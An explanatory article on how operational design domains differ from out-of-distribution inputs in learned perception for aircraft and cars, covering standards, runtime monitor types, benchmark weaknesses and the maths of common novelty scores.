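# Out-of-distribution inputs and out-of-domain situations in learned perception

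## What are an operational design domain and a training distribution?

A learned perception component is a program that turns sensor data into an estimate of what surrounds a vehicle, such as the position of a runway or the presence of a pedestrian. Engineers fit it to a large collection of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They or a regulator then approve it for use under a written set of conditions, called its operational design domain. In service, the component may receive an input unlike the data it was fitted to, which machine-learning researchers call an out-of-distribution input. The vehicle may also enter a situation that the written conditions exclude. Either is a reason to distrust the component's output, and the two often occur together, but the first is a property of the input and the second is a property of the vehicle's situation.

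In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) considered a small case, an air taxi coming in to land at a vertiport (a landing site for such aircraft). A downward-facing camera sends images to an object detector, which marks any people it finds on the pad. If it finds someone, the landing cannot begin, and the aircraft may have to divert to another vertiport. The team flew this scenario at Cochstedt airport in Germany, using a drone for the air taxi and puppets for the people.

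In this example, a situation is the state of the aircraft and its surroundings at a given moment. For instance, the drone might be 35 m above the airfield at noon, moving at 4 m/s, with a puppet near the edge of the pad. An input is the sensor data the detector receives from that situation, here a single camera frame. The same situation can produce different inputs, because frames vary slightly from one exposure to the next and a laser scanner would record a cloud of points instead of an image.

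A runtime monitor is software that runs beside the component during operation, checks a condition, and triggers a response when the condition fails. The usual arrangement in aviation follows F3269-21, a standard practice from the standards body ASTM. A monitor checks the outputs of a complex function, and when they cross a limit engineers set in advance, a switch transfers control to a recovery function. This gives developers another route to certification when they cannot show before deployment that the complex function is safe. Torens and colleagues extended the arrangement to the detector's inputs. Their monitor can be a domain monitor, which checks whether the current situation meets the conditions of the domain, or a novelty detector, which flags inputs that score as unlike the training data.

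### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" comes from road vehicles. SAE International, the engineering association behind the six levels of driving automation, published the standard definition in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. An operational design domain is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof" is meant to work. These conditions can restrict the environment, place and time of day, and they can require that some feature of the road or traffic be present or absent. The standard explicitly leaves the list of conditions open-ended.

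SAE's examples show the usual attributes of an operational design domain. One vehicle drives only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another system works only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

Suppose a highway feature requires clearly visible lane lines, and the lines fade for a short stretch. The feature keeps operating for a while by using a digital map or the vehicle ahead, for example. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the feature prompts the human to take over. SAE International notes that transient changes like the short fade do not necessarily count as leaving the domain. A condition such as "lane lines visible" may therefore need a specified duration before anyone can check it.

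How does prose like this become something a computer can evaluate? Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts from attributes, each with a set of possible values: road type (motorway, regional or rural), presence of pedestrians (true or false), operating speed (a number). At a given time and place every attribute takes one value. A statement compares an attribute with a value, so at that time and place the statement is true or false. Shakeri's toy specification has three:

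- road type = motorway
- presence of pedestrians = false
- operating speed < 60 km/h

A situation is inside the domain when all three conditions are true. The domain may contain infinitely many situations, but its specification is a finite list that a person can read. Translating the prose into a formula takes some care even in a toy case, because Shakeri's prose version permits speeds up to 60 km/h, while the formula permits only speeds below 60 km/h.

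Developers can find these attributes classified in ISO 34503, a 2023 standard. Shakeri objects to calling such a list a taxonomy of the operational design domain. The list describes the roads, weather and traffic that any vehicle might meet, whereas a domain belongs to one system and changes when its designers change the sensors. The objection is about naming, but it is fair, because a list of attributes without limits does not exclude anything.

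The 2021 text of J3016 is still current, though a revision is coming. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, has the catalogue status "to be revised", and DIN, the German standards body, lists a successor project under the same title that began in August 2023.

### The domain of the aircraft and the domain of its detector

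SAE's definition applies to a driving system or one of its features, such as a traffic-jam pilot, but not to a single neural network inside the system. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses separate terms for the whole system and for the part that contains the learned model. Torens and colleagues quote both definitions in full from the second issue of the agency's concept paper on artificial intelligence. The "operational domain" is the set of conditions for which designers built the whole AI-based system, in line with its concept of operations, the document that describes how people will use it. The "operational design domain" is the corresponding set for the part with the learned model, which EASA calls the "AI/ML constituent".

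(Shakeri's "operational domain" is something else again: the whole range of surroundings in which vehicles travel, whatever any one of them can handle. The vocabulary has not settled, and a reader who moves between the road and aviation literatures has to check which level an author means.)

The Cochstedt flights show how far apart the two levels can be.

| Attribute | Domain of the aircraft | Domain of the person detector |
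|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | four partly overlapping geofences at the airfield, depending on the phase of the mission |
| Light and weather | daylight, good weather | no separate entry |

Each of the detector's narrower limits controls something that changes the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, the frame may blur at higher speed, and a tilted camera shows people from another side, with a different outline. The geofence (a virtual boundary on the map) keeps the background plain, because beyond the airfield the camera would pick up trees, streets, cars and houses. Torens and colleagues based the numbers on their training data and engineering judgment. They chose the speed limit quite informally. They regularly flew their drones at up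 to 10 m/s, and the first tests gave clear images, so they kept that range.

At 70 m the drone is well within its own limits but outside its detector's. The same is true below 20 m, where every landing ends, so the check for people on the pad has to happen above that height. A monitor that checked only the aircraft's limits would give no warning in either case.

EASA's definition for the learned component also lets the permitted range of one parameter depend on the value of another. For example, a designer might set a lower maximum speed at low altitude, where the ground crosses the frame faster. The definition refers to the "range and distribution" of the parameters, which brings the domain closer to the training data than SAE's wording does.

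Deriving a component's domain from the system's still depends on engineers' judgment. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes engineers allocating the system's operating conditions among the layers that will contain machine learning, so that each layer has its own domain. Engineers understand this step less well than its equivalent in conventional aircraft development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still found that EASA requires developers to define both domains without telling them how. Werner's *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) proposed a table format based on ISO 34503 to fill this gap.

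EASA's wording may yet change. The second issue of the concept paper dates from March 2024. EASA published its successor on 3 June 2026, but still listed it as a proposed issue in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation directors (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August, according to EASA's announcement (2026), which also describes an extension to operations with no human present. EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it published a first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

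### Training data and the training distribution

The person detector's training data are images with labels that mark where the people are. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs closely match the labels. The theory that justifies trusting the model on new images makes the strong assumption that every example, a pair of an input *x* and a label *y*, is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution, P_train(*x*, *y*), and that the inputs in service come from the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. When it holds, the error rate on test images that the model has never seen is a fair estimate of the error rate in operation. Otherwise, the estimate may still be good, but the theory no longer justifies relying on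 it.

Developers cannot observe the training distribution, P_train, directly; they see only samples drawn from it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the population, which is the actual distribution in the world where the system will work, from the sample available during development. That sample includes the validation and test sets as well as the training set, so any measure of how well a model generalises is an approximation, and flaws in data collection can bias it.

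A sample can miss rare cases in the distribution it was drawn from. If one in 10,000 frames from the training distribution shows a person lying under a tarpaulin, the chance that 5,000 independent draws include no such frame is 0.9999 to the power 5,000, or about 61%. The chance is higher for real footage because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 5,000 of them amount to far fewer independent draws.

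EASA, as quoted by Torens and colleagues, defines out-of-distribution data as data "sampled from a different distribution than the one of the training data set". It adds that data collected at a different time, perhaps under different conditions or in a different environment, are likely to be out-of-distribution.

Taken literally, this definition depends on where an input came from, not on what it looks like. Suppose all the training flights took place in June, and a December flight produces a frame indistinguishable from a June one. The December frame is out of distribution by this definition, but no software could detect that from the frame alone. The tarpaulin frame, by contrast, comes from the training distribution but may still look like nothing in the training set. Practitioners therefore compute a score of how far an input departs from the training data and call the input novel when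 the score is high enough. People use both "novel" and "out-of-distribution" to mean either the literal property or a high score, which does some harm because a monitor can measure only the score.

Researchers sort departures from the training distribution by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(*y* | *x*), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. Brightness and contrast fall, but a person in the picture is still a person, and the correct label is still one the model can give.

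A semantic shift changes what the inputs contain. The simplest case is a class of object that was absent from training, such as electric scooters. Nobody foresaw them when many of the standard road datasets were compiled, and according to Abrecht and colleagues, a detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The detector has no correct label to assign. Hodge and colleagues also call a shift semantic when the meaning of an existing label changes, so that p(*y* | *x*) changes while p(*x*) stays fixed.

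### A condition on situations, a distribution over inputs

Write *S* for the set of all possible situations and *X* for the set of all possible inputs. The operational design domain is a subset of *S*. Every situation is either inside or outside it, even if nobody on board can tell which. People write the domain down before operation begins, and others can read, dispute and amend it. The training distribution is defined over *X* (strictly, over inputs paired with labels) and assigns probabilities to regions of that space. It results from where, when and with which camera the engineers gathered their data, rather than from a written specification, and they have only a sample from it. Abrecht and colleagues make the same distinction for road vehicles, separating the distribution of pixels or laser points that feeds a network from the description that people give in terms of weather, road features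 and traffic.

A domain therefore specifies which conditions are allowed, but not how often each occurs. "Altitude 20 to 50 m" includes both 21 m and 35 m, though the training flights may have supplied thousands of frames at one height and a handful at the other. Two teams could collect images inside the same written domain, one on summer mornings and the other on autumn afternoons, and end up with different training distributions. A training distribution has no natural boundary, so someone has to pick a threshold to decide whether a frame falls inside it, and a different threshold can change the answer for the same frame. Neither the domain nor the distribution determines the set of inputs on which the model's output is correct, which is called the model scope.

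## How can novelty and domain membership come apart, and why are they confused?

A sensor connects situations to inputs. Write *w* for a situation in *S*, and *D* for the operational design domain. The sensor turns *w* into an input

*x* = *h*(*w*, *ε*)

where *h* stands for the optics, the image chip and the processing behind it, and *ε* is noise, meaning whatever varies from one exposure to the next. Domain membership is a property of *w*. No sensor reading enters into Shakeri's formal conditions, for instance. Novelty is a property of *x*, and a novelty detector usually computes its score, *s*(*x*), from nothing else.

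A drone hovering inside its domain may send an ordinary frame and, a moment later, one that electrical interference has filled with speckle. The speckled frame is novel, although the drone has not moved and every written condition still holds. Novelty also depends on which sensor supplies *x*. Abrecht and colleagues point out that different sensors on one car have different data distributions, so the same scene can produce a novel camera image and an ordinary laser scan.

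Different situations can produce the same input *x*, because a camera leaves out most of a situation. A sharp frame of an empty road does not show the car's speed, and it may not show which country the car is in. If one situation that could have produced the frame is in the domain *D* and another is not, no calculation on *x* alone can determine which one occurred.

### The four combinations

An input can be familiar or novel, and its situation can be inside or outside the domain, which gives four cases. The landing examples below use a domain that *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) specifies for a network that finds the runway in a camera image. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight with no fog or rain. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one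 runway. The cone runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path between 2.2° and 3.8°, with further limits on sideways deviation and the aircraft's attitude.

The makers of a motorway pilot might train it around Munich and approve it only for dry weather in that area. The Munich restriction comes from *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
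|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Road: ordinary traffic on a dry motorway near Munich. Landing: a clear-day approach on a 3° path to a marked runway | Road: ordinary traffic on a dry motorway near Nuremberg. Landing: the same clear-day approach on a 4° path |
| Novel input | Road: a truck lying on its side across one lane. Landing: a clear-day approach through a camera that has slipped out of focus | Road: a carriageway under snow. Landing: an approach in thick fog |

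Suppose someone uses a novelty detector to decide whether the vehicle is inside its domain. It is right about ordinary Munich traffic and the snow. It misses the Nuremberg motorway and the steep approach, and it raises false alarms for the overturned truck and the defocused camera. These two alarms are wrong only about the domain, and a safety engineer would probably still want them.

The overturned truck example comes from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), which also describes a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no class for dogs, and people in winter coats in front of a pedestrian detector trained in summer. A domain defined by road types, weather and speeds would exclude none of these.

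### Three traffic signs

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. They consider three signs that could each cause trouble.

The car is outside its domain when it is on a Chinese road, whatever the signs look like. China's speed-limit signs show a black number in a red ring, much as Europe's do, so the car could be far outside its domain while its camera delivers an ordinary image. Conversely, a Chinese road sign hanging over a restaurant door in Lyon would be a novel input to a car that is still inside its domain.

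A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in only a handful of training images, so the model may never learn it. Hodge and colleagues place it in the part of the domain that the training data cover inadequately. Its images come from the training distribution but may still get high novelty scores.

The model failed to learn the last sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings happened to produce a model that gets this sign wrong. The training set might contain plenty of pictures of the sign. If it does, a detector that compares inputs with the training data has no basis for flagging the sign.

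Hodge and colleagues call both the rare sign and the unlearned sign out-of-distribution "with respect to" the model, though inside the domain. For the unlearned sign, the term means that the model is likely to be wrong, not that the input departs from the training data.

### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call such an input out of model scope, and define the scope formally. Let *f* be the model and let Ω be an oracle that returns the correct answer for every input. The model scope is

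*M*_f = {*x* in *X* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

The scope is specific to one trained model. If the developers retrain the network from a different random start, the scope will probably change, even though the written domain and the training distribution stay the same. Nobody can list all the images in it, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible image.

The scope also depends on what counts as correct. Dario and colleagues accept a predicted runway box only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. Most applications require only 50%, and with that threshold the same network would have a larger scope. An output can also be wrong without doing harm. In Abrecht and colleagues' example, a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires the car to stop for another sign that also requires it to stop.

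A novel input can be within a model's scope, meaning that the model handles it correctly, and a familiar input can be outside it. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, in steps. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. It is not obvious at which step the images become out-of-distribution, but wherever one draws the line, the network still classifies some images beyond it correctly, and it misclassifies about 6% of the originals. An image of a class absent from training, however, is always outside the model's scope.

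Scope, like novelty, is defined on *x*. If a parked van hides a child from the camera, a pedestrian detector that reports no pedestrians is correct about that image. The danger is in *w*, so a monitor of the image or the network can't be expected to detect it.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues built their classification of runtime monitors on these three sets, grouping monitors by what they read and what they are meant to detect. Earlier work had come from separate communities, with dependability engineers checking operating conditions and machine-learning researchers looking for statistical anomalies, often without saying whether the anomalies were in the input or in the model.

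| Monitor | What it reads | How it decides | Version in the landing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain monitor | The input and, usually, other sensors | Rules taken from the written domain | Compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the approach cone |
| Distribution monitor | The input, possibly with data from other sensors | Statistics learned from the training data | Compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the ranges seen in training |
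| Model-scope monitor | The model's internal features or its output | Signs that go with wrong outputs | Checks whether a detection's internal features fall in the region occupied by correct detections in training |

The domain and distribution monitors can run before the network does, but the model-scope monitor can run only after it. Most published "out-of-distribution detectors" use the network's internal features or its confidence, so Dario and colleagues reclassify them as model-scope monitors. They argue that an alarm from inside the network is ambiguous, because the image may be unusual or the network may have made an error on an ordinary one. They would also judge these monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions rather than by whether they recognise images from another dataset.

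This usage has not become standard. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use the same three labels for runway detection but define them differently. They place out-of-distribution monitoring on the output side, where it can mean disagreement between several networks given the same image. Dario and colleagues would classify that disagreement under model scope. For Valentin and colleagues, an input is out of model scope when the network detects too few task-relevant features in it, such as runway edges. They introduce the idea for an image that is well inside the domain, and on which the networks agree, but in which the model has not detected enough of these features. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check what each monitor measures rather than rely on its label.

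The landing experiment gives some idea of how weakly the three properties can be related. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the runway detector was wrong on 20.2%. Dario and colleagues report how many right and wrong outputs each monitor rejected, as shares of all images, and from these one can work out how often each monitor fired in the two cases. The domain monitor rejected 23% of the images that the network got wrong and 20% of those it got right. For the distribution monitor the figures were 20% and 19%, and for the model-scope monitor 20% and 8%. In other words, being outside the approach cone or having unusual brightness said almost nothing about whether the network was wrong on these images. That is no criticism of the domain monitor, whose purpose is to keep the aircraft within conditions that somebody has assessed. It does show that neither of the first two properties can stand in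 for model scope. (The distribution monitor did much better on images that the team had deliberately corrupted.)

### Drawing the training distribution inside the domain

Dario and colleagues compare the three sets by drawing them all in the space of images. The domain is the set of images that meet its conditions, and the training distribution is a region entirely within it. They acknowledge that this nesting is a choice, because in theory the two "are not related to one another" and either can extend beyond the other. They chose it because developers generally define the domain first and then collect data to represent it, as safety authorities recommend.

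Their own data did not fit the drawing. The training images came from LARD, a public dataset of runway approaches, and only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) were inside the approach cone. The team deleted the rest before training, which was sensible, but it means they had to create the nesting and check it.

Someone who sees only the drawing could also easily conclude that a separate monitor for departures from the domain is redundant. If the training distribution lies wholly inside the domain, every input outside the domain is out-of-distribution, so a perfect novelty detector would catch every departure. Dario and colleagues nevertheless use a separate monitor for departures, which reads the aircraft's position and attitude. They reserve the term "OOD threat" for inputs that are novel but inside the domain.

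The diagram also places each image definitely inside or outside the domain. This works for the landing dataset because every image comes with a record of the aircraft's position. Without that record, an image has no definite place if it could come from either a situation in *D* or one outside it.

### The premises behind "not novel, therefore inside"

It is possible to state exactly what someone must assume to treat a quiet novelty detector as proof that the vehicle is inside its domain. Let *X*_in be the set of inputs that situations in *D* can produce, and *X*_out the set that situations outside *D* can produce. The inference needs three premises:

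- Coverage: the training distribution covers all of *X*_in and nothing else.
- Detector: the score is low for exactly those inputs that belong to the training distribution.
- Visibility: *X*_in and *X*_out have no input in common.

If the detector accepts *x*, then by the detector premise *x* belongs to the training distribution, and by coverage it is in *X*_in. By visibility, no situation outside *D* could have produced *x*, so *w* is in *D*. If the detector rejects *x*, then *x* is not in the training distribution. Because that distribution covers all of *X*_in, no situation in *D* could have produced *x*, so *w* is outside *D* whether or not visibility holds.

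Both premises fail. A detector raises false alarms inside the domain when the training data leave part of it out, as any finite sample of a varied world will, and it misses departures when the data include inputs from outside the domain. For example, a detector fitted to all 12,212 landing images would have learned to accept approaches that the written domain forbids. As for the detector premise, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common methods measure something else, such as how unsure a classifier is between the classes it knows.

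Neither more data nor a better detector can fix a failure of visibility, where the image doesn't show whether the system is inside its domain. Cheng and colleagues concede that a standard detector is unlikely to distinguish a picture of Munich from one of another German city. The missing information has to come from a different sensor, in this case a satellite positioning receiver.

### How the two tasks became one

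Many writers rely on these premises, but few state them. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims hold only inside the domain, then write that knowing when a system has left it is "the job of" out-of-distribution detection. They later say that the limits engineers set for rain or wind form the basis for the boundary between in and out of distribution. Their survey does use "out-of-distribution detection" as an umbrella term that includes outlier, novelty and anomaly detection, and their traffic-sign example distinguishes the cases. Problems arise when an engineer fits a detector from the survey to training images and assumes that it will detect when the system has left the domain.

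Cheng and colleagues turn the assumption into a formal requirement. The states that the detector treats as in-distribution should be a subset of the specified domain, so that the detector can filter out everything else. The requirement is clear, and a team could test it with data from outside the domain, but it can be met only where visibility holds. They address the Munich problem by writing the domain in terms of attributes such as weather and the features of pedestrians, which fits the specification to what is visible in the detector's input.

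Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, use "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably and define domain membership by the distribution of the training data. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) equates the hazard of driving in environments too different from those the perception system was trained for with the machine-learning problem of out-of-distribution samples. The detector it proposes as a remedy operates on *x*, although the hazard concerns *w*.

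Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, stretch the word "domain" the other way. They contrast the domain that people write with the network's "actual" operating domain, which consists of arrays of numbers and has gaps that no human description would suggest. This actual domain is close to model scope. In one of their examples, a network labels street art on a wall as a bus. They warn that relying too heavily on the human version gives false confidence, partly because conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are not necessarily the ones that are hard for the network.

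"Out-of-distribution" is also ambiguous. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that researchers may believe they have made general progress when their result holds for only one meaning. The similar abbreviations add to the confusion. Engineers write ODD for the operational design domain and OOD for out-of-distribution, and the survey by Hodge and colleagues contains the phrase "ODD filters" where it should say "OOD filters". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, has the same error in a caption.

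Detecting a domain exit can be kept separate from detecting novelty. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for a vehicle leaving its domain, and the claims about detecting the exit do not rely on novelty. The argument requires the vehicle to classify the domain's parameters, such as snowfall, correctly and then compare the result with the permitted conditions. One suggested indicator for checking the argument in service is how often the vehicle fails to detect snowfall.

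### What the benchmarks reward

The standard tests of novelty detectors probably encourage the confusion. Researchers need test images that they know to be familiar or novel, but the boundary of the training distribution is too fuzzy to determine which are which, as Guérin and colleagues observe. Researchers commonly treat the test images of the training dataset as familiar and those of another dataset as novel. Among other pairings, Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For larger images, ImageNet has become the default familiar set, according to *ICONIC-444* (2026). Another method is to leave a class out of training and use its images as novel ones.

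Such a test involves no vehicle and no written domain. A picture counts as "outside" if it comes from the other dataset, and pictures from that dataset usually look different as well, so the design of the test makes the two properties coincide. The test includes no case like the Nuremberg motorway. A detector can earn a high score by telling house numbers from animals, and a reader who sees that score reported as out-of-distribution detection may take it as evidence that the detector would notice a car leaving its domain.

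Even as tests of novelty, these pairings separate familiar from novel images less cleanly than they appear to. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) examined the four collections that researchers traditionally pair with ImageNet. They set a similarity threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass, and found that between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly outside images passed it too. They also confirmed that one image appears in both ImageNet and Places, one of the four. They then tested seven detectors, using each of seventeen datasets in turn as the familiar one, and the detectors' ranking changed repeatedly. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, every detector accepted more than 80% of the novel images for at least one dataset. A top leaderboard rank therefore does not predict how well a detector will recognise novelty elsewhere,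 let alone whether it can recognise the edge of a domain.

### When the premises nearly hold

The inference can still be useful. It works best when every condition of the domain visibly changes the image and the developers used those same conditions to select their training data.

Sämann and Gross tested such a case with computer-generated driving scenes. They trained a network on 2,392 images of dawn and treated dawn as the domain. Night, fog, rain, winter, and even ordinary summer driving all counted as outside it. Their detector tries to rebuild each image from the network's internal features, and the result should be less accurate for unfamiliar images. The scores for single images of dawn overlapped with those for the other conditions. But dawn is recognisable in camera images, and averaging the scores over 50 consecutive images separated it completely from the other conditions. Collecting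 50 images at five a second takes ten seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 250 m. The 100% separation is also weaker evidence of general performance than it appears, because the 1,775 dawn test images make only about 35 such averages.

Training data have a reasonable chance of covering a very narrow domain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for an emergency braking system that responds to pedestrians, in a domain restricted to one object per scenario. This system also uses a detector based on reconstructing the image. The restriction allows a simple rule that once the detector has rejected an object, the system treats it as anomalous in every later frame.

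Fog on a runway approach is an intermediate case. The landing domain excludes fog, and fog changes the whole image. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their test images, the distribution monitor flagged about 95% of them at the heaviest setting, 79% at the middle one and 40% at the lightest. It also flagged 19% of the clear images, so it was only about twice as likely to raise an alarm in light fog as in clear conditions. The monitor flagged nearly all the images with a little added random camera noise too, though the written domain does not mention such noise. A pilot who received the alarm would not know whether the aircraft had flown into weather outside the domain or the camera needed repair.

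## What does a novelty detector measure?

A novelty detector flags an input *x* when its score, *s*(*x*), exceeds a threshold, *τ*. Developers rarely have examples of the novel inputs that concern them, so they usually set *τ* using familiar inputs, for instance so that 95% of those inputs score below it. The common formulas for *s* fall into a few families, and a high score means something different in each.

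Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel images flagged against the share of familiar images flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that the detector tends to score familiar images higher than novel ones. A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many novel images. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.90, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts about 43% of novel ones.

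### Statistics of the image

The simplest detectors never touch the perception network. For the runway images, Dario and colleagues reduced each picture to four numbers: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that have a lower and an upper limit, to each number across the training images. From each curve they took a low quantile *a* and a high quantile *b*, the values that cut off its extreme ends. Writing *m*_j for the *j*-th number, the detector accepts an image when

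*a*_j ≤ *m*_j(*x*) ≤ *b*_j for *j* = 1, 2, 3, 4

The detector rejects an image if any one of its four numbers is out of range, so rejections add up even when each range is wide. If each range excludes 2% of the training images and the four numbers vary independently, the detector rejects 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of the training images.

An alarm here means that the picture is darker, greyer, busier or plainer than nearly all the training pictures, and an engineer can see which. The four numbers don't measure the picture's content, and turning a runway image upside down changes none of them. Dario and colleagues point out that detecting a semantic shift takes a method that can interpret what is in the image.

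### Distance in the network's feature space

Most detectors get at the content through a trained network. The layers of a classifier turn an image *x* into a list of numbers, *z* = *e*(*x*), called its features. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. Training pushes images of the same class towards similar features, so each class forms a cluster, and a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the nearest one. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square serves as the score:

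*s*(*x*) = min over classes *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

Here *μ*_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction.

Take one class and two features, which might respond to the left and right edges of a runway. Both average 5 with a variance of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. Σ then has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and an image that deviates from the averages by (*a*, *b*) gets the score

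(*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19

- Image A has features (7, 7), so it deviates by (2, 2). Its score is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2.
- Image B has features (7, 3), so it deviates by (2, −2). Its score is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80.

If the features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 99% of familiar images score below 9.2. Image A passes easily, but image B, which has one strong edge and one weak one, raises an alarm. Straight-line distance would not separate them, because both are equally far from the centre. Checking the features one at a time would not separate them either, because each feature of each image is only two standard deviations from its average. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan use the same geometry in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023) to explain why a monitor should not examine neurons in isolation.

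A nearest-neighbour score does without the bell curve. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest of them, *z*_(k):

*s*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*_(k)‖

In either case, a high score means that the network represents the image differently from the training images. The score therefore depends on the network as well as the image, which can produce odd blind spots. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without pen marks, then tested detectors on photographs with them. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. Most of the 40 detectors they tested, on seven benchmarks, did worse when the foreign object looked unlike the region the classifier relied on. To rule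 out a quirk of the dataset, they also recoloured the objects digitally and tested again.

Image A scored only 4.2 because it deviated in a direction in which the training features already vary a lot, and the formula discounts such deviations. Anthony and colleagues explain their result the same way. They found that changes in the colour of the foreign object lie mostly along such directions, so an object can look obviously out of place to a person and barely change the score.

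### Boxes around recorded activations

Another family replaces distance with a record of where the network has been. In *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) survey monitors that store an outline of the values seen in chosen layers during training and compare new values with it in operation. The simplest outline is a box, which keeps the smallest and largest value of every feature. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues recorded the features of correct detections only, divided them into *K* groups and drew a box around each:

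accept *x* if *z* lies in at least one of *B*₁, …, *B*_K, where *B*_k = {*z* : *l*_kj ≤ *z*_j ≤ *u*_kj for every feature *j*}

The monitor is built to accept every input whose features it recorded, which a distance threshold doesn't guarantee. The number of boxes affects what else it accepts. Suppose the training features in the example above range from 2 to 8 on both axes. A single box would contain image B at (7, 3), even though no training image lies near that corner of the box. Several small boxes along the diagonal would leave that corner uncovered, so the monitor would flag B.

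A monitor can also keep a cruder record of only whether each neuron is active (1) or inactive (0). It stores every pattern from the training data and raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from all of them in more than a set number of places. Cheng and colleagues note in their tutorial that an unseen pattern can mean either that the input is out-of-distribution or that the developers collected too little data.

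### Confidence scores

The cheapest scores use only the network's output. The softmax function converts the logits *f*_c(*x*) into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*(*c* | *x*) = exp *f*_c(*x*) / Σ_k exp *f*_k(*x*)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and the novelty score is what remains:

*s*(*x*) = 1 − max over *c* of *p*(*c* | *x*)

A high score means that the network is undecided between the classes it knows. The energy score uses the same logits without converting them into shares:

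*s*(*x*) = −log Σ_k exp *f*_k(*x*)

Suppose one image produces the logits (4, 1, 0) and another (10, 7, 6). The gaps between the logits are the same, so the largest softmax probability is 0.94 for both. The first image has the higher energy, −4.1 compared with −10.1, so it counts as more novel. Energy therefore reflects whether there is strong evidence for any class, which the softmax probability misses because it depends only on how the classes compare.

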